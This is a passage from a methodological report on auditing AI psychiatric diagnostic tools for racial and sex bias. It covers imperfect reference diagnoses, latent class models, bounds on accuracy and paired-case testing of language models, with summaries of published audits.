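Each later outcome that might replace experts' opinions has its own weakness. A diagnosis can stay the same for years because it is right or because clinicians copied it. Antipsychotics relieve psychosis in mania as well as in schizophrenia, so a good response doesn't distinguish the two disorders. A patient whose bipolar disorder went unrecognized may never receive lithium, which leaves no response to assess. Hospital admission depends on insurance, family support and who called an ambulance or the police, as well as on illness.

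Starke and colleagues would still judge a tool by whether it helps patients get better, and they give a philosophical reason. Evaluators usually assume that a label is true if it corresponds to a fact about the patient, but schizophrenia has no gold standard to check this against. They turn instead to the philosopher William James, who held that ideas are true insofar as they are useful, and to Hasok Chang's modern version of that view. For Chang, a statement is true if people need it to carry out a coherent activity successfully. Because the world can make an activity fail, a belief isn't true just because it is convenient.

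The goal of medicine is to help patients. Starke and colleagues compare schizophrenia with lupus, an autoimmune disease that is more common in women and in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent. Using ethnicity to diagnose lupus could help patients get the right treatment. But readily diagnosing Black Americans with schizophrenia did not improve their well-being and may have led to harmful medication. To find out whether a program should use ethnicity, developers could build one version that does and one that doesn't, then compare treatment results in each ethnic group. A version that uses ethnicity might do better for schizophrenia if it corrected for past overdiagnosis.

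Starke and colleagues answer three objections to judging diagnostic programs by their usefulness. The first is that usefulness is the wrong test for some diseases. They reply that ordinary accuracy is enough when the cause is well understood, as in type 1 diabetes. The second is that usefulness is hard to measure. They agree, and ask researchers to state which outcomes they chose, such as symptoms, hospital stays or patients' own reports. The third is that a program could benefit most patients at a minority's expense. They would prevent this with a fairness rule, possibly John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off, and suggest that regulators reject programs that perform worse in ethnic minorities.

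They don't address unequal care, which is a serious problem for that last proposal. Suppose a tool correctly identifies 180 patients with schizophrenia in each of the invented clinic's groups. If 70% of the White patients and 40% of the Black patients then receive adequate treatment, and half of those treated improve, 63 White patients and 36 Black patients will get better. A regulator who compared the groups' outcomes would reject the tool because of the care that followed, even though it was equally accurate in both groups.

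A randomized trial within each group avoids part of the problem. If clinics randomly assign some Black patients to assessment with the tool and others to ordinary assessment, both sets face the same barriers to treatment, so a difference in their outcomes comes from the tool. The trial would still understate how much an accurate diagnosis could help Black patients if they had better care. Developers also couldn't use it to find out which diagnoses were wrong, so a tool that helped nobody would be hard to fix. Usefulness is therefore a good final test of a tool but a poor replacement for a reference diagnosis during development.

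### What to report about the reference

Readers can't judge a reference diagnosis unless researchers explain how they reached it, and many don't. Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 randomly selected studies that used expert panels, best-estimate diagnoses or LEAD. On average, the studies left out a third of the information that Eijsbroek's team considered essential. Most did not report how the experts received the data, what training they had, how they combined the evidence or how often they agreed.

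The resulting LEADING guideline has 20 reporting items, which cover, among other things, the length of follow-up, the experts' backgrounds, whether they saw the result of the test under evaluation, whether they first diagnosed independently, and how they settled disagreements. No item explicitly covers whether the experts could tell the patient's race or sex. An evaluator can report this, along with the results of the guessing test, under the item on how the experts received the data.

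STARD-AI (2025) extends STARD, an established checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, to AI tools. STARD already asks authors to describe the reference standard in enough detail to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and state whether the people applying it knew the new test's result. It also asks how they handled inconclusive results, which would apply to the 290 children for whom Cognoa's aid gave no answer. STARD-AI adds or modifies 18 items, which ask authors to describe their datasets, the AI tool and how they evaluated it, and to consider algorithmic bias and fairness.

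Both are reporting guidelines, so a study can follow them completely and still use a biased reference. For example, a company would comply if it scored its tool against diagnosis codes from health records and said so. The most useful addition for a fairness evaluation would be to report the tool's error rates for each group against at least two reference diagnoses with different weaknesses, such as one from a blinded panel and one from a fresh interview. If the gap between groups changes direction when the reference changes, the evaluator can't yet say which group the tool disadvantages.

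## Estimating accuracy when no reference diagnosis can be trusted

An evaluator who has several reference diagnoses but can't trust any of them can still try to estimate how accurate each one is. The statistical methods for this come largely from research on infections and animal diseases, where there is often no definitive test either. All of these methods rely on assumptions in place of a known correct diagnosis. In a fairness evaluation, the most convenient assumption is usually that clinicians are equally accurate with every group, but that is what is in dispute.

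### Correcting a rate for known errors

The share of patients with a diagnosis includes correct and wrong diagnoses, so it equals sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Solving for prevalence, the share who truly have the disorder, gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

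The invented clinic's doctors diagnose schizophrenia in 22% of White patients, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The formula estimates the true prevalence as 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%. For Black patients, the observed rate is 34%, and the same sensitivity with 80% specificity gives 0.14 / 0.70, also 20%. But if we assume that the doctors are as specific with Black patients as with White patients, the estimate for Black patients becomes 0.29 / 0.85, or 34%. Both estimates fit the records, so the result depends on an assumption about clinician bias that the correction can't test.

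Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that a test's accuracy depends on the population, and that the prevalence formula can return impossible values when the accuracy entered is wrong. This happens with the PHQ-9. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, analyzed a US national health survey in which 788 of 8,301 adults (9.5%) scored 10 or more. Pooled validation studies put the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity at 85% each, and with those figures the formula gives a major depression prevalence of −8%. At 85% specificity, people without depression would produce more positive screens by themselves than the survey found in total, so the questionnaire must be more specific in the general population than in the validation studies.

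Köse and colleagues avoided negative estimates by using a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the ranges to fit the data, but the ranges stayed wide. With no prior information about prevalence, the estimate was 3.9% at a cut-off of 13, with an interval from 0.2% to 12.7%. At a cut-off of 5, the interval ran from 0.3% to 87.8%. An evaluator who applies clinicians' error rates from a study in Cincinnati to a clinic elsewhere should expect similar trouble.

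### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A latent class model estimates the accuracy of each of several imperfect sources, such as clinicians, questionnaires, panels or AI tools, from how often they agree. It treats the patient's true condition as an unobserved ("latent") fact and does not require any source's accuracy to be known in advance.

The basic model assumes conditional independence, meaning that the sources' errors are independent given whether a person has the disorder. If so, two sources can agree more often than chance only because both respond to the disorder:

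share both diagnose − (share A diagnoses × share B diagnoses) = p(1 − p) × (S<sub>A</sub> − F<sub>A</sub>) × (S<sub>B</sub> − F<sub>B</sub>)

Here p is the prevalence, S is a source's sensitivity and F is its false positive rate. A source that agrees strongly with the others must therefore be good at separating ill people from healthy ones.

For the model to have a unique answer, the data must provide at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. Three sources can produce eight patterns of yes and no, which give seven independent counts because the total number of patients is fixed. There are also seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), so the data are just sufficient. With two sources, there are only three independent counts for five unknowns, so many different answers fit equally well.

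In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two diagnostic sources by adding a second population. Each population supplies three independent counts, six in total. If each source is equally accurate in both populations, there are six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. The method requires the prevalences to differ, and Lewis and Torgerson note that it can perform very poorly when they are similar.

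Dawid and Skene (1979) extended the idea to many raters and more than two diagnoses. Their procedure starts from a rough guess at each patient's diagnosis, such as the majority opinion, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing. This suits a hospital where each patient sees only a few of many psychiatrists. But if most of the psychiatrists share a bias, the procedure will rate those who don't as inaccurate and give their opinions less weight.

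Psychiatric researchers have known about these methods for decades. *Measuring diagnostic accuracy in the absence of a "gold standard"* (1994) encouraged psychiatrists to use them cautiously, and only to supplement evidence such as outcomes, family history and laboratory studies.

### Why racial groups can't be the two populations

If an evaluator with two sources uses Black and White patients as Hui and Walter's two populations, the model assumes that every source, including the clinicians, is equally accurate with both groups. Only prevalence can differ, so the model attributes any disparity in diagnosis to a difference in illness. If the evaluator instead lets accuracy vary by group, there are ten unknowns and still only six counts. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* let the accuracy of malaria tests vary between subpopulations and had to add constraints to get simpler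 models.

One approach is to use two settings with different rates of schizophrenia, such as an outpatient clinic and an emergency department, and fit the model separately for each racial group. This allows for the possibility that clinicians are less accurate with Black patients, but it assumes that they are as accurate in a rushed emergency department as in a clinic. A better design uses three sources and fits a separate model to each group, so nothing has to be equal across groups or settings.

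A study of burnout shows how much depends on the equal-accuracy assumption. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* (Shoman, Hartnack and colleagues, 2025) compared a checklist that doctors complete with a questionnaire that patients complete, in two populations of 42 Swiss and 100 Belgian patients. Earlier studies had treated the questionnaire as correct and estimated the checklist's specificity at 29% in Switzerland and 60% in Belgium. The latent class model estimated it at 82% (interval 59% to 100%).

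The improvement may be real, since an accurate checklist will look poor when compared with a flawed questionnaire. But the Belgian doctors completed the checklist during or just after the consultation, while the Swiss doctors completed it later from their clinical reports, so it is doubtful that the checklist was equally accurate in both countries. The doctors also relied partly on what patients told them, which the questionnaire records too, so the two tests could share errors. Shoman and colleagues checked for shared errors by adding terms for them to the model and found no clear sign of any. However, the basic model already needs all six counts, so the check had little chance of finding them.

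### When the sources share their mistakes

Shared mistakes are the most serious problem for evaluating an AI tool, because developers often train these tools on clinicians' diagnoses. Suppose an evaluator at the invented clinic collects three diagnoses for each Black patient: one from the clinic's doctors, one from the model that copies them, and one from a blinded panel that catches 90% of cases and wrongly diagnoses 5% of other patients. The panel's mistakes are independent of the doctors' mistakes. A latent class model that assumes all three sources are independent gives these results:

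| Source | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True false positive rate | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's doctors | 90% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Copying model | 90% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Blinded panel | 90% | 50% | 5% | 8% |

Because the doctors and the copying model always agree, the latent class model can fit the data only by estimating that both are perfect. It estimates that 34% of Black patients have schizophrenia and that the panel, the best of the three sources, misses half of them. For White patients, it estimates the panel's sensitivity at 75%. An evaluator who believed these results would conclude that the panel was biased against Black patients and that the copying model was flawless. A real tool makes some mistakes of its own, so the distortion would be smaller, but it would still usually favor the tool and the doctors.

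Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying one another. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain that severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so the tests miss the same mild cases. In psychiatry, several sources might likewise all mistake a healthy person with unusual but harmless beliefs for someone who is ill.

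Lewis and Torgerson show how much assuming independent errors can change an estimate of prevalence. They analyzed 200 subjects who had each taken three tests. Their model estimated a prevalence of 36.2% when it allowed two of the tests to share errors among people with the disease, and 18.3% when it assumed independence. They also describe one of the few checks of such a model against a definitive test. In that check, of 666 people, the model estimated a prevalence of 42% when the true figure was 54%, and it overestimated the accuracy of the tests.

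*Clinical and Methodological Factors Related to Reliability of the Best-Estimate Diagnostic Procedure* (1997) applied a latent class model to psychiatric diagnoses of 134 people from large families in which schizophrenia or bipolar disorder was common. A research team that knew the relatives' diagnoses diagnosed each person. Two psychiatrists also diagnosed each person, working separately from records edited to hide that information. A panel of four then discussed each case, but the researchers left its diagnoses out of the model because the panel included the two psychiatrists, so its diagnoses were not independent of theirs.

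For five of the seven disorders, including schizophrenia and bipolar I disorder, the model fitted significantly better when it allowed blinded and unblinded diagnoses to differ in accuracy. The unblinded team and the blinded panel disagreed about 20 people, and in 19 cases the unblinded diagnosis was closer to the diagnosis most common in the family. This is good evidence that expectations about a patient can change a diagnosis, though these expectations concerned family history, not race. The accuracy estimates are less secure because the team and the blinded psychiatrists used the same recorded interviews and medical records. If an interviewer failed to ask about a manic episode, both groups could have made the same mistake.

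### Reducing the damage from shared mistakes

The simplest remedy is to choose sources that work differently. A tool that reads doctors' notes, a panel that reads the same notes, and the doctors themselves all depend on what the doctors asked. A patient's questionnaire and an interview with a relative have other weaknesses, but they are less likely to share errors that come from the doctors' questions. Before running the statistical model, the evaluator should find out which diagnoses and texts the developer used to train the tool. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are likely to be dependent, based on how the tests work.

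An analyst can also add terms to the model that allow particular sources to share errors. Each term adds an unknown, and with three sources the basic model already uses all the independent counts. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that adding such a term left too little information for a unique estimate, so they developed a procedure to limit the number of unknowns. A fourth source raises the number of independent counts to 15, and the basic model then has nine unknowns, which leaves room for six extra terms. But four sources form six pairs, and each pair could share errors among ill people and among healthy people, so there are 12 possible terms.

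Keddie and colleagues used a simpler approach, which gives each person a single unobserved value that makes all the related tests more or less likely to be right. They simulated results from five tests on 500 people, 1,000 times for each scenario. When tests shared errors and the model didn't account for them, the estimates were biased. They recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure that any exist, because doing so reduced precision only slightly.

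Modelling shared errors doesn't help much if the analyst doesn't know which sources share them. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), models that included the correct pairs of dependent sources performed substantially better than models that assumed independence, although their performance varied. The researchers also tried including every pair and shrinking the unnecessary terms toward zero. This worked reasonably well when sources shared errors only among ill people or only among healthy people, but the models often failed to converge when the pattern was more complex. A tool that copies clinicians will share both their missed diagnoses and their false ones, so it belongs to the harder case. Okkaoglu and colleagues also report that common checks of model fit are unreliable for identifying which sources are dependent.

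The strongest remedy is to have a blinded panel diagnose a random subsample, use its diagnoses as the reference, and use the remaining records to make the results more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes a method for this. In each group, the evaluator uses the panel-diagnosed patients to estimate how the probability of the disorder depends on the tool's score and on details such as age and insurance. The evaluator then applies that relationship to every other patient and calculates the tool's error rates from the resulting probabilities. In large samples, the estimates remain valid even if the fitted relationship has the wrong form, as long as it includes the tool's score and its yes-or-no answer.

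Gao and Gronsbell tested a model that identified depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 patients with trusted labels and 28,766 without. They found no significant difference in error rates between White and non-White patients. Their method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5%. A similar reduction at the invented clinic would shrink the panel's margin of error for tool A's gap in false positive rates from about six percentage points to 4.5.

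The method requires a random sample, or weights that correct for how the evaluator chose the patients. It also can't fix a biased panel, because the other records only make the estimate more precise. In simulations, a rival method that made stronger assumptions gave intervals that were supposed to contain the true gap 95% of the time. They contained it about 70% of the time with 400 trusted labels and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the additional data narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate.

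Some machine-learning researchers are trying to detect biased labels without any trusted ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an audit that looks for labels that conflict with patterns in medical images and checks whether they are concentrated in one group. It works when the bias is moderate and the errors can still be distinguished from the underlying image. The researchers treat its results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of the error rate. Such an audit is less promising for psychiatric notes, because it would need the notes to contradict a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor who made the diagnosis also wrote the notes.

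### How biased the reference would have to be

If the evaluator can't measure clinician bias, the next best thing is to calculate how much of it would change the verdict on a tool. When the tool's mistakes and the doctors' mistakes are independent, the tool's true sensitivity depends on the doctors' false positive rate, F<sub>r</sub>, but not on their sensitivity:

true sensitivity = (share both diagnose − F<sub>r</sub> × share the tool diagnoses) / (share the doctors diagnose − F<sub>r</sub>)

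Of the invented clinic's 1,000 Black patients, tool A diagnoses schizophrenia in 276, the doctors in 340, and both in 181. The table shows what those counts imply under different assumptions about the doctors. For White patients, the tool's sensitivity is 90% if the doctors wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in 5% of those without it.

| Doctors' assumed false positive rate, Black patients | Implied share with schizophrenia | Tool A's implied sensitivity |
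|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 58% |
| 10% | 30% | 64% |
| 15% | 25% | 73% |
| 20% | 20% | 90% |

If the doctors are equally accurate with both groups, tool A misses far more Black patients than White patients. The gap in sensitivity falls to five points only if the doctors wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in about 19% of Black patients who don't have it. The records don't show whether they do, but an evaluator can judge whether that figure is believable by comparing it with re-diagnosis studies. The counts rule out a rate much above 22%, because the tool's sensitivity would then exceed 100%.

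This calculation still assumes that the tool's mistakes are independent of the doctors'. Without that assumption, the evaluator can only calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data. Suppose the evaluator knows that the doctors' false positive rate with Black patients is exactly 20%, so that 180 of their 340 diagnoses are correct and 160 are wrong. The tool could have repeated all 160 wrong diagnoses and found only 21 of the 200 people with schizophrenia, a sensitivity of about 11%, or it could have found all 200. The doctors' error rate is therefore of little use unless the evaluator also has some idea of which patients they misdiagnosed.

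Fogliato and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for COMPAS, the reoffending score. Its AUC for White defendants was about 0.69. If 5% of White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% had, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

Small errors could also change whether a tool passed a calibration test. COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration by race, but 20 undetected reoffenders with the same score would have been enough to make it fail. A tool the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data failed because it appeared to overestimate White offenders' risk. It would have passed if about 7% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

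*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates the laborious work of deriving a new formula for each fairness measure and each kind of error. The analyst draws a diagram of how the recorded diagnosis might come to differ from the truth, sets a limit on how often it does, and adds any other assumptions. Software then searches for the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. It can also account for wrong labels and missing people together, which would suit a clinic that never assessed some people who were ill.

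Fawkes and colleagues applied this to 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research. In one example, if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing, a model trained to satisfy equalized odds could have had the worst possible score on that measure, though this is a worst case and not a likely one. Across the datasets, the measures most sensitive to wrong labels were those that compare between groups how often patients with a positive result have the disorder. Equalized odds was less robust than the false positive rate or the share of missed cases alone, because it depends on the worse of the two.

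The most robust measure was demographic parity, which requires only that a tool give the diagnosis equally often in each group. It hardly uses the labels, which makes it robust but also makes it a poor measure of fairness if schizophrenia is more common in one group.

Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can make a result look secure, so analysts should begin with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time. For tool A, the evaluator would first report that its sensitivity for Black patients could be anywhere from 11% to 100%. If the evaluator then assumed that the tool and the doctors make mistakes independently of each other, and that the doctors' false positive rate is between 5% and 20%, the range would narrow to between 58% and 90%. The evaluator would have to defend the independence assumption, which would be difficult if the company had trained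 the tool on the clinic's diagnoses.

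## Testing whether a patient's race or sex changes the AI's answer

A paired-case test checks whether a tool treats otherwise identical patients differently. The evaluator gives the tool the same case twice, changing only the patient's group, for example from a White man to a Black man, and compares the two answers. This comparison doesn't require a trustworthy diagnosis to score the tool against. The experiments on psychiatrists with invented patients used the same idea, but a psychiatrist who reads one case twice will notice the repetition. Software can process both versions of thousands of cases, and each run can start without any information from the previous one.

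### Choosing the cases

Clear-cut cases can hide bias. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 short cases, half of them unmistakable anorexia nervosa and half ambiguous. Ten language model configurations diagnosed anorexia in nearly all of the clear cases, whatever the patient's race or sex, but in only 24% of the ambiguous ones, where their answers differed widely between groups. An evaluator should therefore choose mostly cases that could fit either of two diagnoses clinicians confuse. For schizophrenia, that means patients with both psychotic and mood symptoms.

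The case must also require the tool to make its own judgment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a pilot in which each case included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models repeated that rating in every response, so the pilot could not have detected bias, and the researchers removed the rating. In psychiatry, an earlier diagnosis, a PHQ-9 total or an antipsychotic prescription could have the same effect. If the real records given to the tool will include such details, the evaluator should run the test with and without them.

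### Signaling the patient's group

The simplest way to vary a patient's race or sex is to state it, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman." But developers train language models to avoid overt stereotypes, as *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* explains, so a stated race may make a model cautious when a subtler cue would not. *CLIMB* (2024), a benchmark for bias in medical language models, uses names instead because an explicit label may reveal what is being tested.

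Stating a patient's sex and implying it with a name can give different results. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, descriptions of ADHD symptoms and made it match each one to women, men or the unrelated word "basketball." With the words "women" and "men," the model generally linked the symptoms to women more often than the sex ratio in a sample of adults with ADHD would predict. With names such as Kristin and Shawn, its answers were less skewed, and some came close to that ratio. Matching symptoms to a sex differs from diagnosing a patient, but the result is a good reason to test with both explicit labels and names.

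An evaluator should use several names for each group, because a single name can affect the AI's answer in its own way. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. One model, Gemma 3, rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a 10-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have mistaken the effect of his name for an effect of race.

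A tool that chats with patients or reads transcripts also needs to be tested on different dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score possible answers while a developer trains a chatbot. These models were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences for African American Language than for mainstream English. When the same text was written in both dialects, they often gave the African American Language version a lower score. A chatbot trained with such scores could learn to respond worse to some patients even if nobody mentions race.

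*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and had models score the writers for traits such as intelligence. Bias was stronger when a model was given both texts together. A diagnostic tool assesses one patient at a time, so the evaluator should submit each version separately. Dialect pairs are harder to write than name pairs because most of the words change, so someone fluent in both dialects should check that the two versions describe the same symptoms.

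### Counting the changes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same text. The evaluator has to measure how often identical prompts produce different answers, a rate called the noise floor, before attributing a change to the patient's race.

Suppose the invented clinic tests a tool on 500 different ambiguous cases, each with a White and a Black version:

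| | Black version: schizophrenia | Black version: another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| White version: schizophrenia | 90 | 20 |
| White version: another diagnosis | 40 | 350 |

The tool gave the same answer to both versions in 440 cases. In 40 cases it diagnosed schizophrenia only in the Black version, and in 20 only in the White version. McNemar's test uses just the cases that changed:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

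If race made no difference, each pair with differing diagnoses would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur about 1% of the time (p is about 0.01). The tool diagnosed schizophrenia in 26% of the Black versions and 22% of the White versions, a gap of four percentage points (95% confidence interval about one to seven).

The evaluator then runs the White version of every case a second time. Suppose the two answers differ in 50 of the 500 cases, or 10%. The Black and White versions differed in 60 cases, or 12%, which is only slightly more often than the tool changes its answer to an identical case. But random changes should split about evenly between the two directions, and these split 40 to 20. The uneven split, rather than the 12% rate, is therefore the evidence of bias.

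Race can also affect individual diagnoses without changing overall rates. If swapping the patient's race changed 30 diagnoses in each direction, McNemar's statistic would be zero and the two groups would receive schizophrenia diagnoses equally often. But if identical prompts gave different answers in only 2% of cases, race would still be changing many patients' diagnoses. An evaluator should report both the number of changes in each direction and how often identical prompts give different answers.

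Young and Matthews tested 24 model configurations and found that changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did, by a median of half a percentage point. One model changed its pain rating in 35% of repeats of an identical prompt, so an audit that reported only how often its answers changed with race could have made it look biased.

If a tool's answer changes as much with eye color as with race, the tool is unstable in general, which is a reason to reject it but not evidence of racial bias. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the hospitalization risk of 50 invented patients, then added irrelevant details such as eye color and whether the patient likes chocolate. With more details, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from the original scores under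 all four wordings of the prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's mostly did not.

### How many cases are enough

The 500 pairs in the example come from 500 different cases. Ten cases run 50 times each would also produce 500 pairs, but one badly written case could then decide the result. The evaluator can run each version several times, but should average the repeats and count each case once.

Young and Matthews treated cases this way in the larger of their two studies, and found that six cases were too few to produce a statistically significant result. All six would differ in the same direction by chance 2 times in 64, so the lowest possible p was 0.031, which is not significant after correcting for comparisons with seven patient groups. Most of their evidence comes from another 50 cases written by a clinician. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a much larger test,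 which gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds.

A biased tool can pass a small test. If 50 pairs produce four changes in one direction and two in the other, the gap is again four points, but McNemar's statistic is only 0.67 and the interval runs from about −5.5 to +13.5 points. The difference isn't significant, but the true gap could still be serious. The evaluator should therefore set a tolerance in advance, such as three points, and pass the tool only if the whole interval lies within it.

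Young and Matthews applied this stricter standard to pain ratings. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. The results for opioid prescriptions were less precise, so the researchers say only that they detected no difference, not that none exists.

### Testing the exact configuration

A paired-case result applies only to the configuration tested, including the model, the prompt wording and the rule that turns the output into a diagnosis. Lin measured how much these choices affect depression symptom scores by treating each of 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule as a separate "rater." The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, almost three times the 10.5% explained by stable differences between patients.

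Some of the choices that affected the results had no clinical meaning. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all," changed the share of people a rater flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Running one model in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions.

Conclusions about groups also depended on the rater. On the patients' own questionnaires, women and men differed by 0.2 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In the raters' scores, the difference was reversed for 16% of raters and statistically significant for 14%. With a gap this small, chance could reverse the direction for some raters, but a clinic using only one rater could not tell whether it had picked one of them.

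A newer or more expensive model isn't necessarily fairer. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Mini was right about anxiety disorders for 71% of both White and non-White participants, while GPT-5 Mini was right for 69% of White participants and 56% of non-White participants. In the eating disorder study, Claude 3 Haiku diagnosed anorexia in 46% of the ambiguous cases, while the more advanced Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 13%. The evaluator should therefore repeat the paired-case test whenever the vendor changes the model, its prompt or the software that runs it.

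### Audits of language models in mental health

In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025) gave ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3. Each case had three versions. One didn't mention race, one gave the patient a name common among Black Americans, and one stated that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 outputs for bias.

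TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* reports that a patient's race barely changed the models' diagnoses but often changed their treatment plans. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication for an ADHD case when it stated the patient's race. Claude suggested guardianship, in which someone else makes decisions for the patient, in depression cases only when race was explicit. An evaluator who compared only diagnoses would have missed these differences, so a test should cover everything the tool recommends.

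The evidence from that study is weak, however. Gershengoren (2025), in *Generative AI*, an appraisal for a society of hospital psychiatrists, points out that the researchers collected only one response per condition. They therefore had no measure of how much a model's answers vary between identical runs, and some of the changed plans may be ordinary variation. The study also had no version with a White patient, so the researchers couldn't rule out that a model changed its plan whenever a case mentioned any race.

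McCalla and colleagues varied patients' race, sex, age, income, English fluency and urban or rural home while keeping the clinical text the same. They collected 11,520 diagnoses, most in October 2025 and the rest in February 2026. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed major depression in 25% of White, 62% of Black and 71% of Latine patients, and anorexia in 25% of White and 46% of Asian patients. The odds of a depression diagnosis were higher for Black patients than for White patients in all ten configurations, with a pooled odds ratio of 6.09. The researchers describe this as "over 6 times more likely," but the rate was about 2.5 times as high.

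The researchers ran each case once, but random variation between runs can't explain gaps this large. When they re-ran 192 cases on eight of the configurations with a slightly different randomness setting, 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same. Even if every change had occurred in an ambiguous case, only about 5% of the ambiguous cases would have changed.

Strangely, none of the ten configurations diagnosed depression in any White woman in 720 tries, while they diagnosed it in about half of the White men. Black men had roughly half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White men had, so the overall excess of depression diagnoses among Black patients came entirely from women. Such uniform results from five developers' models could reflect a shared stereotype, or the clinical text could have accidentally differed between groups. The cases are public, and anyone who wants to rely on the size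 of these effects should check them first.

The test also can't show which patients were misdiagnosed. One ambiguous case in the paper describes a withdrawn patient with flat mood and little appetite who denies any preoccupation with food or weight. That sounds more like depression than anorexia. If it is depression, the misdiagnosed patients are those the models gave another diagnosis.

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini, filled in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire as 120 kinds of people would, defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough compared the 28,800 responses with a US national health survey instead of comparing pairs of answers. This shows how much depression a model associates with each group when it has no information about the patient's symptoms, but it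 doesn't test diagnosis.

Every simulated group Keough could compare with the survey scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, and 18.2% of the simulated people reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults. On average, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey but about 0.14 points lower in the simulation. The gap was smaller than in the survey for two of the models, and close to zero or reversed for the other two. The gap between women and men was nearly the same, at 0.84 points in the simulation and 0.94 in the survey.

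Most of the survey data are from 2005 to 2018. Americans have reported more depression since then, which would explain about one point of the excess. It wouldn't explain why the racial gap disappeared unless depression had risen by different amounts in each group. The models also put a third of the simulated people in a different severity category when given the same prompt a second time.

By contrast, the pain study by Young and Matthews found no statistically significant differences after correction for the whole study. In November 2026, they tested 17 models on the same patients with different identities, making 1,386 comparisons. Six comparisons were significant within a single configuration, and all six favored Black patients, who received slightly higher pain ratings or more offers of an opioid. The study covered newer models than the psychiatric audits did, including Beam, released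 in October 2026. But pain isn't a psychiatric diagnosis, and the researchers didn't register their analysis in advance.

The literature probably overstates how often medical models are biased. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and reported that 22 found bias. They warn that researchers are less likely to publish null results. Their summary of the individual studies lists four that found little or no bias, which doesn't fit the total of 22.

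None of the mental health audits covers the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest model Panda and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and McCalla and colleagues left out GPT-5, which was already available, because they hadn't updated their software. A clinic considering a current model therefore can't rely on any of these results and has to run its own test.

### What a paired-case test can miss

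A tool can pass this test by giving every patient the same wrong answer. In the pain study, the smallest Llama model gave every patient with the same case the same pain rating, whatever their race or sex. It also chose the clinician's recommended answer in only 5% of responses to the clinician-written cases, usually because it offered a higher dose. A different dose isn't always worse care, but equal treatment alone is no reason to choose this model. Similarly, Lin found that, across raters, how consistently they scored the eight depression symptoms was almost unrelated to how well they identified people with a positive questionnaire.

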